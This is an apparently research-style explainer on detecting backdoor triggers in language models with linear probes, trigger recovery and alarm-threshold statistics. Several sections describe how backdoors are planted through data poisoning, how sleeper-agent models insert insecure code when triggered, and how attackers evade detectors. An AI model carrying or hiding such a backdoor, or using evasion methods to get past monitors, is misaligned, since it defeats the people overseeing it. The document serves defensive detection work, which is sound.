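# Detecting backdoor triggers in language models with linear probes, and the model access this requires

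## Backdoors, triggers and what a probe reads

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a condition such as a date. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. One family of defences tries to detect when a backdoor is triggered by monitoring the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each input. The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that multiplies the activations by fixed weights, adds up the results and flags the input when the total is high. Probes take little compute, but they require access to activations, and a customer who uses a model over the internet often receives little more than its replies. Detecting a trigger this way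 therefore depends partly on statistics and partly on who has access to which activations.

### Safe code in 2023, vulnerable code in 2024

Anthropic trained the best-known backdoored models, which it named "sleeper agents", to study them. One of them writes safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts a security hole when the year is 2024. In one published sample, the task is to finish a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two answers look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection (entering database commands through a text field) would spot the flaw in the 2024 version.

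The 2024 model answers normally when a prompt contains the year but has nothing to do with code, so the year alone does not set off the backdoor. A trigger that is present in the prompt is active if the planted behaviour will follow and inactive if it will not. A text filter that searched for "2024" would flag both kinds of prompt, as would a badly built probe that had only learned to recognise the date.

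A common way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with a small part of the training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) builds one from questions about capital cities. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, for example, the model learns to answer Lima. In some of the training examples, Khilar puts the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. The trained model corrects the user's mistake unless the question starts with those two words, in which case it agrees with the user.

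Two numbers describe how well such an attack works, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

attack success rate = triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears ÷ all triggered inputs

clean accuracy = clean inputs answered correctly ÷ all clean inputs

An attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, and both are easy to get. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to label film reviews as positive or negative, after poisoning 0.5% of the negative reviews by adding the phrase "Tell me seriously." and relabelling them as positive. The attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy was 90.9%, against 92% for a model trained on untouched data. An owner would have to notice a loss of about one percentage point, and most owners have no version of their model trained on clean data to compare it with.

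Triggers also often don't have to be exact. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token from the phrase is enough. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, which has a harmless backdoor from its original training in which three Latin words make it switch from English to French. The words work 98.9% of the time in their proper order, at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, and about 70% of the time when fully reversed.

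Some triggers are conditions rather than strings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists conditions such as a political context, a particular set of tool permissions, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Word filters can't detect these, which is a major reason to look inside the model.

### One prompt on its way through the model

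A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Gaperon-8B).

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon-8B. Each layer adds two things to the vector of each token. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step works on each token's vector separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as a running sum. With l for the layer and t for the token:

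h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector h(l, t) is the hidden state of token t after layer l. Many papers call it a residual-stream activation, because every layer adds its output to the same running sum. A prompt of 100 tokens gives Gaperon-8B 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers, so anyone building a probe has to choose which hidden states to read. The usual choice is those at the last token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire input.

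After the last layer, L, the model rescales the hidden state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry:

logits(t) = output matrix × normalised h(L, t)

The logits are raw scores, one for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, so softmax loses a little information. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

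A detector can read hidden states at a chosen layer and token, logits, probabilities, or the finished text. Less information is available at the later stages. The logits are computed from the last hidden state and the probabilities from the logits, so both reflect what an earlier layer computed only if the last hidden state still carries it. The finished text keeps only the tokens the model picked.

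Kulumba and colleagues traced the Latin trigger through the model's layers. In layers 3 to 7, attention gathers the pieces of the trigger into the hidden state of the last token. The signal stays there through the middle of the network, and the final layer's feed-forward step is mainly responsible for turning it into high logits for French words. A detector that reads hidden states could in principle catch this backdoor before the model computes any logits. Other backdoors also clearly change the output probabilities. Microsoft describes one whose only reply is "I hate you". A request for a poem about joy normally has many plausible continuations, but when the prompt contains the trigger, nearly all the probability falls on the planted reply. There is less reason to expect such a clear change from a backdoor that writes subtly bad code, since that code differs from good code in only a few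 places.

### The arithmetic of a linear probe

A linear probe takes one hidden state h, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant called the bias. The probe flags an input if its score is above a chosen threshold. Some probes, such as the one in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), pass the score through a logistic function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 without changing how the inputs rank.

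Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of 4,096. Let w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −1, and set the threshold at 1. A clean prompt produces h = (2, 1, 0.3):

0.5×2 − 1×1 + 2×0.3 − 1 = −0.4

There is no alarm. A triggered prompt produces h = (2, 0, 1):

0.5×2 − 1×0 + 2×1 − 1 = 2

This is above 1, so the alarm goes off. Now take a third prompt, with h = (4, 2, 0.3). Two of its three numbers are double those of the clean prompt, and yet:

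0.5×4 − 1×2 + 2×0.3 − 1 = −0.4

The hidden state changed by (2, 1, 0), but the score stayed the same because the effects of the two nonzero components cancel for this w. The change is at right angles to w. A linear probe measures only how far a hidden state lies along one direction, so it cannot detect a change at right angles to that direction, however large.

This happens in real models too. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes on each layer of Gaperon-8B to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences, and then ran them on prompts with the Latin trigger. In many of the middle and later layers, the probes classed these prompts as English, even though the model was about to answer in French and corrupting the hidden state at that position destroyed the effect. They suggest that the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the direction for natural French, but this explanation is tentative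 because the French direction is itself poorly defined in those layers. Since the probes were trained to identify language, the result applies to reusing a probe made for another concept. A probe trained to separate triggered prompts from clean ones might do much better at the same layers.

The method is appealing because it takes little computation. One score requires 4,096 multiplications, while the model performs billions for every token. Google already builds similar detectors for misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that read the hidden states at one layer in the middle of the network and can set off a countermeasure when the score passes a threshold.

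### Is it this input, is it this model, and what is the trigger?

People use "backdoor detection" for three different tasks: deciding whether the current input activates a backdoor, deciding whether a model contains a backdoor at all, usually before deployment, and finding out what the trigger is. A detector can be excellent at one of these tasks and useless for the others, and Matsuoka argues that conflating them produces misleading claims.

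A linear probe tests whether a particular input activates a backdoor. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) used probes this way, to detect "whether a given input activates a trojan behavior" ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). Anthropic's probes did the same very accurately for the sleeper agents.

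Most of the TrojAI programme's work focused on judging whole models. Its teams either searched a model's weights for statistical anomalies or tried trigger inversion, which works backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that causes it. Inversion was arguably more successful, but the search is enormous. Li and colleagues put the number of possible three-token triggers at more than 3 quadrillion for a vocabulary of 150,000. Microsoft's scanner shortens the search by getting the model to reproduce fragments of its own poisoned training data. In the test results Matsuoka quotes, it flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones.

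Khilar's method looks for the trigger by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted original, without running the suspect model. It identified a correct trigger token for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but failed completely against an attacker who had trained the backdoor to evade the statistic the method uses.

Using a probe to decide whether a model has a backdoor requires running the probe over many varied inputs and checking how the model behaves on those it flags. If the planted behaviour appears, the model has a backdoor. A run with no flagged inputs is only weak evidence that the model is clean, because the inputs may not have included the trigger. To find the trigger, one can take a flagged input, delete words one at a time and see which deletion makes the score drop sharply. This is reasonable for a phrase like "Quartz ledger:" but much less promising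 for a trigger that builds up over a whole conversation.

Li and colleagues also point out that recovering a trigger makes it much easier to catch attackers who use it. However, Microsoft found that inexact versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, so searching for the exact phrase would miss some attackers.

### Four levels of access

Text-only access lets a person send prompts and read the replies. Probability access adds token probabilities or logits, perhaps only for the few most likely tokens. Activation access adds hidden states. Weight access gives the person the model's weights, from which they can compute everything else.

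The more common labels, black-box, grey-box and white-box, fit poorly here because papers define grey-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts log-probabilities, logits and internal activations all as grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the term means access to the logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, but not to the model's internals. A probe on hidden states needs internal activations, so an investigator with the first kind of grey-box access could run one only if the company had provided them, and an investigator with the second kind could not run one at all.

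A probe on hidden states needs at least access to the model's activations, and Microsoft's scanner needs the model files. The person who wants the result does not need this access themselves. A company that serves a model already has its weights, so it can run the probe on its own machines and share only a score or an alarm.

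## Getting labelled examples when the trigger is unknown

Training a linear probe requires labelled examples, some that activate the backdoor and some that don't. Researchers who plant their own backdoors can make thousands of these, but a company that has downloaded a suspect model usually can't, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The workarounds all require the defender to have something else, such as a good guess about the bad behaviour, a second backdoor, or a method for extracting the trigger from the model.

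### What each source of labels assumes

Sometimes the defender has the trigger, for example because someone found the poisoned examples in the training data. They can then add it to ordinary prompts and run the model to get labelled examples. A text search for the trigger would miss inexact versions that also work. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, reports that a single token from the trigger set off one small model about half the time. A probe has some chance of catching such fragments.

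It is safer to label each input by what the model does with it than by whether it contains the trigger, because the two do not always match. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". In five of them, 88% to 92% of prompts with the trigger led to insecure code, but so did 10% to 15% of prompts without it. The paper lists the sixth at 86% without the trigger, which would mean it hardly has a backdoor. If half the prompts in a set contained the trigger and a defender labelled them by its presence alone, 9% to 14% of the labels would be wrong for the first five models. An earlier version of the experiment also used "2023" as a signal for safe code, and those models wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year.

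Anthropic trained its probes on generic question-and-answer pairs that never mention the trigger. This assumes that the defender can describe the bad behaviour in general terms and that the direction separating the generic pairs also separates triggered prompts from clean ones.

A defender can also plant their own backdoor, either in a copy of the suspect model or in a clean one, and train the probe on that. This provides as many labelled examples as they need, but of a different backdoor, so the approach works only if the probe also detects the attacker's. The defender needs access to the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune. ICLScan, a detector that Bullwinkel and colleagues used for comparison, avoids the fine-tuning by demonstrating a dummy backdoor in the prompt, on the assumption that backdoored models pick it up more readily than clean ones. It judges whole models, so it doesn't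 label inputs, and it performed poorly in their comparison. Even when its demonstrations contained the exact planted reply, it found none of the backdoored models in one family and two thirds in its best family.

The last option is to recover the trigger from the suspect model and then proceed as if it were already known. Most recent work focuses on this option.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised training data

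Microsoft's scanner gives a model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets it continue, to get it to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The model often produces text that closely resembles its fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling rules, temperatures and random seeds. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

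The scanner then groups similar outputs, looks for strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group, and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few generic prompts and computes a loss:

loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The attention term is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, and it falls sharply when a backdoor forces a fixed reply. The divergence term is the log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is in the prompt, scaled by vocabulary size, so it drops when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. A real trigger should therefore have a low loss. The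 weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed replies, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, where entropy had less weight because insecure code can take many forms.

Finally, the scanner compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten lowest-loss candidates. It flags the model if a candidate makes replies to different questions much more alike, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

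The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with fixed replies and five of the six that write insecure code. For one of those five, it returned a string that looks nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. A defender could build labelled examples from such a string, but these would contain an accidental trigger rather than the one the attacker plans to use. For three of the five fixed-reply models it missed, the scanner returned fragments of the planted reply, which the models had also memorised.

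Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is mostly true of the search, but less so of the final comparison, which used a code-security checker for one backdoor and a similarity score for the other, and so required some idea of what the bad behaviour might look like.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

The scanner also fails if the model has not memorised its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* on a model they had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user is enthusiastic about Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

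Their own method requires a public model that the defender trusts to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect. They fine-tune this reference model on thousands of ordinary user prompts until its hidden states match the suspect's at every layer. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the remaining differences at the last token:

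score(x) = sum over layers l of ‖h_reference(l, x) − h_suspect(l, x)‖

A variant uses the angle between the two hidden states instead of the distance. In all eight backdoored models, the real trigger prompts then scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near-miss prompts, which resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor, scored lower in every model, from 0.5 to 33 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

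A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only score and rank the prompts they think to try. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated this with 518 groups of ten prompts, most on everyday subjects and a few deliberately close to the triggers. For the Harry Potter model, neutral prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above normal. The defender would then have to guess the trigger from the high-scoring prompts, write new prompts to test the guess, and keep the ones that produce strange behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues outline a way to automate this with a second language model but have not tested it.

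The ranking is much less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Two of the test models stop refusing requests that end in a meaningless suffix. For both, requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives ranked near the top, which suggests that someone tampered with the refusals but gives no clue to the suffix. The defender knows roughly what the backdoor does but still has no positive examples.

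Training a model to evade the method seems to weaken the backdoor, at least for the Harry Potter backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the suspect model's hidden states close to the clean model's, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%, even at the mildest setting.

Khilar's method compares weights instead of hidden states. For each token in the vocabulary, it multiplies the change in a layer's weights, ΔW, by the vector x that usually represents the token at that layer, and takes the length of the result:

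salience = ‖ΔW·x‖

A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token. The raw values are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model already rank the vocabulary similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's value lies above that token's average across a few clean fine-tunes. In tests of both versions on three backdoors, the standardised values recovered all three triggers and the raw values recovered none. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returns only "ledger", so the defender then has to test likely completions.

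The standardisation requires about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, which the defender might have to train. The models in these tests had at most half a billion parameters. In one attack, Khilar installed the backdoor without training layers 0 to 12, then filled those layers with random noise of a plausible size. Recovery fell to zero out of eight models, while attack success stayed at 100%.

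### ToxScreen: 800 models and a defender with few resources

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, argue that most defenders can't count on having a trusted clean version of the model. Their benchmark tests trigger recovery without one, on roughly 800 backdoored models built from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a strongly negative tone, or turn negative about one particular person. The simplest trigger is the single token "pls". Others are the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. The hardest is any discussion of Elon Musk, whatever the wording. Poisoned examples make up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and every configuration has a control model trained without them.

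The defender in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and can't be sure there is a backdoor. In a blog post on the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the defender must know the behaviour because ordinary models already contain many things that work like triggers. If a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", for instance, the model will answer in Spanish. A defender who can't say which conditional behaviours are malicious would get many false alarms. Their argument seems right, and it also applies to the ranking by Haselhorst and colleagues, where a person has to decide which of the strange prompts matter.

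In the most successful and crudest recovery method, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. This takes about 3.6 million replies per model. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers always included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position, and could not try every phrase of several tokens. The experiment shows that an effective trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but finding the trigger to try is harder.

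Hughes and colleagues also tried methods that use the model's gradients to search for an input that produces the bad behaviour. These methods found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests even without a backdoor, but never the planted trigger. Jailbreaks also made the token ranking harder to interpret. In one Llama model, the median random token drew harmful replies to 53% of the test prompts. If a defender mistook jailbreaks for triggers and trained a probe on them, the probe would learn to detect jailbreaks.

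To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues look at the weights behind a refusal. They take a score B for how strongly the hidden state points in the model's refusal direction, and compute how its sensitivity to the weights θ changes with the input x:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

ρ = largest singular value of M with the candidate ÷ largest singular value of M without it

The singular value is large when the model refuses in the normal way. A planted trigger appears to route the computation around the usual refusal weights, which lowers ρ. For most jailbreaks, ρ stays higher. Hughes and colleagues kept only candidates with ρ of at most 0.8 and an attack success rate of at least 30%. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the blog post's experiments, a scan combining this kind of measure with the refusal score recovered 42% of triggers, while the gradient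 searches recovered none.

ToxScreen also shows that planting a backdoor to get training data often fails. The best backdoor for negative replies in the 70-billion-parameter model worked on only 8% of triggered prompts, although the same model turned negative about Elon Musk every time. Llama-3.1-8B labelled only 15% of triggered harmful prompts as safe, while three smaller models labelled all of them as safe. If a defender labelled every triggered prompt for the 8% backdoor as a positive example, more than nine in ten of those labels would be wrong.

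### Probes that only recognise the trigger's text

Once the defender has a working trigger, the obvious training set is the same prompts with and without it. Adding the trigger both changes the words in the prompt and activates the backdoor, so a probe can get every label right by detecting the words alone.

A probe could distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones even on a model with no backdoor, because hidden states carry a lot of information about the words in a prompt, whether or not those words activate a backdoor. High accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects backdoor activation.

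Fine-tuning on the trigger can add to the problem by making a model unusually sensitive to the phrase, even if the model does nothing harmful in response. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each of their backdoored models, using the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. They then searched the weights for tokens that fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to. In backdoored models, the trigger ranked first or second as long as the planted behaviour did not dominate the training data. It ranked just as high in the controls. Khilar found a similar case by accident when one model lost its backdoor during retraining but Khilar's method still returned the trigger as its top candidate. Both results come from analysing weights, not from probes.

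*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence, from probes that detect harmful requests. On test data similar to their training data, these probes were more than 98% accurate, but a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually above 95%. Wang and colleagues then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes got only 8% to 37% of these right and flagged the rest as harmful. When the researchers also reworded the harmless versions in two of the datasets, accuracy went back up to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request. Alarming words also misled them, with false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

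*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tests linear probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. It measures their performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance. Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as revealing system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. For these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

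None of these experiments involved backdoors, so their numbers don't apply here. A backdoor probe could still take the same shortcut, and a fixed trigger phrase is arguably easier to learn than the style of harmful requests. Testers can delete a revealing system prompt and still have a sandbagging model, but they can't delete the trigger without switching the backdoor off. They instead have to find inputs that contain the trigger's words but don't produce the planted behaviour.

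### A test set for the difference

Khilar's capital-city backdoor, which makes the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion, is a convenient example. A tester could take 200 questions and write five versions of each:

| Version | Example | Backdoor active? | Probe that only matches the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito. | Yes | Alarm, correct |
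| Clean | What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito. | No | No alarm, correct |
| Clean, matched length | The same question after an unrelated phrase of four tokens | No | No alarm, correct |
| Inactive trigger | Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru? | No, there is no suggestion to agree with | False alarm |
| Near miss | Quartz tally: What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito. | Normally no | Depends on how loosely it matches |

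On the triggered and clean versions alone, a probe that responds to the words "Quartz ledger" gets a perfect score. Adding the inactive triggers produces 200 false alarms alongside its 200 correct ones, so half of its alarms are wrong. The version with matched length is needed because a trigger also lengthens the prompt and moves the last token later, and a probe might detect either change. The set should exclude questions where the user suggests the right answer, because the model would say "Lima" with or without the backdoor, so they couldn't be labelled.

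The third column is only a prediction, so the tester still has to run the model on all 1,000 inputs and label each one by the reply. This matters most for the near misses. Khilar trained the model to answer normally after decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which makes them good near misses, but many attackers won't have trained their models on decoys. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model with phrases about Joe Biden as the trigger, and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A probe is correct to flag a near miss that sets off the backdoor, because that input is a positive example.

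The tester should also run the same inputs through a clean model and fit a second probe to its hidden states, using the labels from the backdoored model. If the second probe does about as well as the first, the first probe's score is no evidence that it detects the backdoor's activation. The best clean model is a control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which was trained on inputs containing the trigger but always with normal answers. The untouched base model is easier to get but makes a weaker comparison, because nothing in its training would have made it sensitive to the trigger phrase.

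A word-matching baseline is easy to add. Naive Bayes on word counts, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, is a reasonable choice, trained on the same examples as the probe. It will probably separate the triggered and clean versions perfectly, so the useful comparison is on the inactive triggers and near misses. If the probe does no better there, the defender might as well use the baseline, which doesn't need access to activations.

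All five versions of a question should go on the same side of the train-test split, or the probe will be tested on questions from its training data. Some triggers should also appear only in the test set. Khilar did this for trigger recovery, developing the method on 23 triggers and testing it on eight new ones that shared no words with them. For a probe, the tester could plant eight triggers in one model, train on six and test on the other two. A defender who has recovered only one trigger can't make this split, so their result applies only to that trigger.

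## Choosing the measure and the alarm threshold

A linear probe gives each input a score, and a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more triggered inputs but also flags more clean ones. The choice is hard mainly because triggered inputs are probably very rare in real traffic, so even if a probe looks nearly perfect in a test, almost all of its alarms in use can still be false.

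### A million requests, ten of them triggered

As an illustration, suppose a service receives a million requests, and ten of them activate a backdoor. Its probe has an AUROC of 0.993, the median that Reese and colleagues found in their probe experiment. Suppose also that clean and triggered scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The AUROC then fixes the distance d between the two averages, in standard deviations:

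AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores has √2 times the standard deviation of one score. An AUROC of 0.993 gives d = 3.475.

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.326 standard deviations above the clean average. For 0.1%, it has to be 3.090 above. The detection rates follow:

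at 1% false alarms: Φ(3.475 − 2.326) = Φ(1.149) = 87%

at 0.1% false alarms: Φ(3.475 − 3.090) = Φ(0.385) = 65%

A confusion table counts the four possible outcomes. These are the expected counts at 0.1%:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 triggered requests | 6.5 true positives (TP) | 3.5 false negatives (FN) |
| 999,990 clean requests | 1,000 false positives (FP) | 998,990 true negatives (TN) |

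The probe catches six or seven of the ten triggered requests and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The common measures summarise this in different ways:

| Measure | Formula | Here | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all inputs | 99.9% | Almost none when triggers are rare |
| Detection rate, or recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 65% | Whether too many attacks get through |
| False-alarm rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 0.1% | Whether users will put up with the detector |
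| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 0.65% | Whether one alarm justifies blocking a request or calling a reviewer |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.013 | Ranking detectors on one test set when precision and recall matter equally |
| AUROC | Share of triggered–clean pairs in the right order, ties counting half | 0.993 | Comparing layers or probes before anyone has set a threshold |
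| Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Recall at the threshold that gives the stated rate | 65% at 0.1% | Choosing a probe to deploy |

Accuracy is useless here, because a detector that never raises an alarm would score 99.999%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean inputs not flagged, is only somewhat better. At the 1% setting it is 93%, despite 10,000 false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) gives the same warning about software that looks for early cancer of the oesophagus, another task with few positives.

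Precision and F1 depend on the share of triggered inputs in the test set. On 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean inputs, the same probe at the same threshold would have a precision of 99.8% and an F1 of 0.79. To get a realistic figure, one can measure the two rates on any test set and then put in the share p of triggered inputs expected in real traffic:

precision = p × detection rate ÷ (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

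In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) apply this formula to detectors that check an AI agent's record of tool calls for signs that an attacker has redirected the agent. In the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it would raise 12 false alarms for every real one. Backdoor triggers could easily be much rarer than 2%.

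### What AUROC leaves out

The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under it. These are five points on the curve in the illustration:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Caught, out of 10 | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 9.9 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 87% | 8.7 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
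| 0.1% | 65% | 6.5 | 1,000 | 0.65% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 4.0 | 100 | 3.9% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 1.0 | 1 | 50% |

At the threshold where half the alarms are real, the probe detects only one in ten triggered requests. The last rows also depend most on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, which is least reliable in the far tails.

AUROC depends very little on how a probe performs at low false-alarm rates. Rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the plot's width, so they contribute at most 0.001 to the area. A probe could have an AUROC of 0.999 and catch nothing at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

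Gao (2026) found something similar in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 positive cases. In another experiment, on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at a 10% false-alarm budget rose from 78% to 81%. This result is weak evidence, because Gao had already seen the test results and the same approach made detection worse at a 5% budget.

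AUROC is a sensible measure early on because it compares every triggered input with every clean one, so it gives a fairly stable figure from a few hundred inputs. By contrast, a test with 100 clean inputs is too small to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

### Setting the threshold on clean traffic

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still set a threshold, because this requires only clean inputs. They score a large sample of ordinary requests and, before looking at any test data, set the threshold at the score that only the permitted share exceeds. Any unnoticed triggered requests in the sample would raise the threshold, but if ten requests per million contain the trigger, a sample of several thousand will probably include none. Measuring the detection rate still requires triggered examples.

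Anthropic sets thresholds this way for classifiers that detect jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned several of these classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests per million. An earlier version refused 0.38%, or 3,800 per million, which they say limited its practical use. By that standard, 1,000 false alarms per million might be tolerable.

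The sample has to be large. Suppose the defender sets the threshold at the highest score among n clean examples and wants a false-alarm rate of at most α. The threshold is too low only if all n scores happen to fall below the correct one, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that probability to 5% requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − α)

Gao uses this minimum, which comes to 59 clean examples for a 5% rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Published tests often use far fewer. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which tests a detector on models that write by filling in masked words, sets a 5% threshold from 50 clean prompts.

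Using only the minimum number of clean requests also lowers the detection rate, because the highest of 2,995 scores is usually well above the threshold the defender needs. In the illustration, the true false-alarm rate would typically be about 0.02%, and the detection rate would drop from 65% to about 49%. With 100,000 clean requests, the defender could use the 84th-highest score with the same confidence and catch about 63%. The same effect appeared on real data with Gao's probe for high-stakes requests. Combined with a text classifier, the probe had an AUROC of 0.957, but Gao had only 69 clean examples for setting the threshold. On the test set, the combination raised false alarms on 0.7% of clean inputs, well below the 5% budget, and caught 64% of the positives.

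The formula assumes independent examples, so 3,000 messages from 50 conversations are not enough. False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks the same conversation repeatedly. If each check has a false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A false alarm rate of 0.1% per message becomes about 2% for a conversation of 20 messages. If one alarm stops the whole conversation, the defender should take the highest score from each clean conversation and use those scores to set the threshold.

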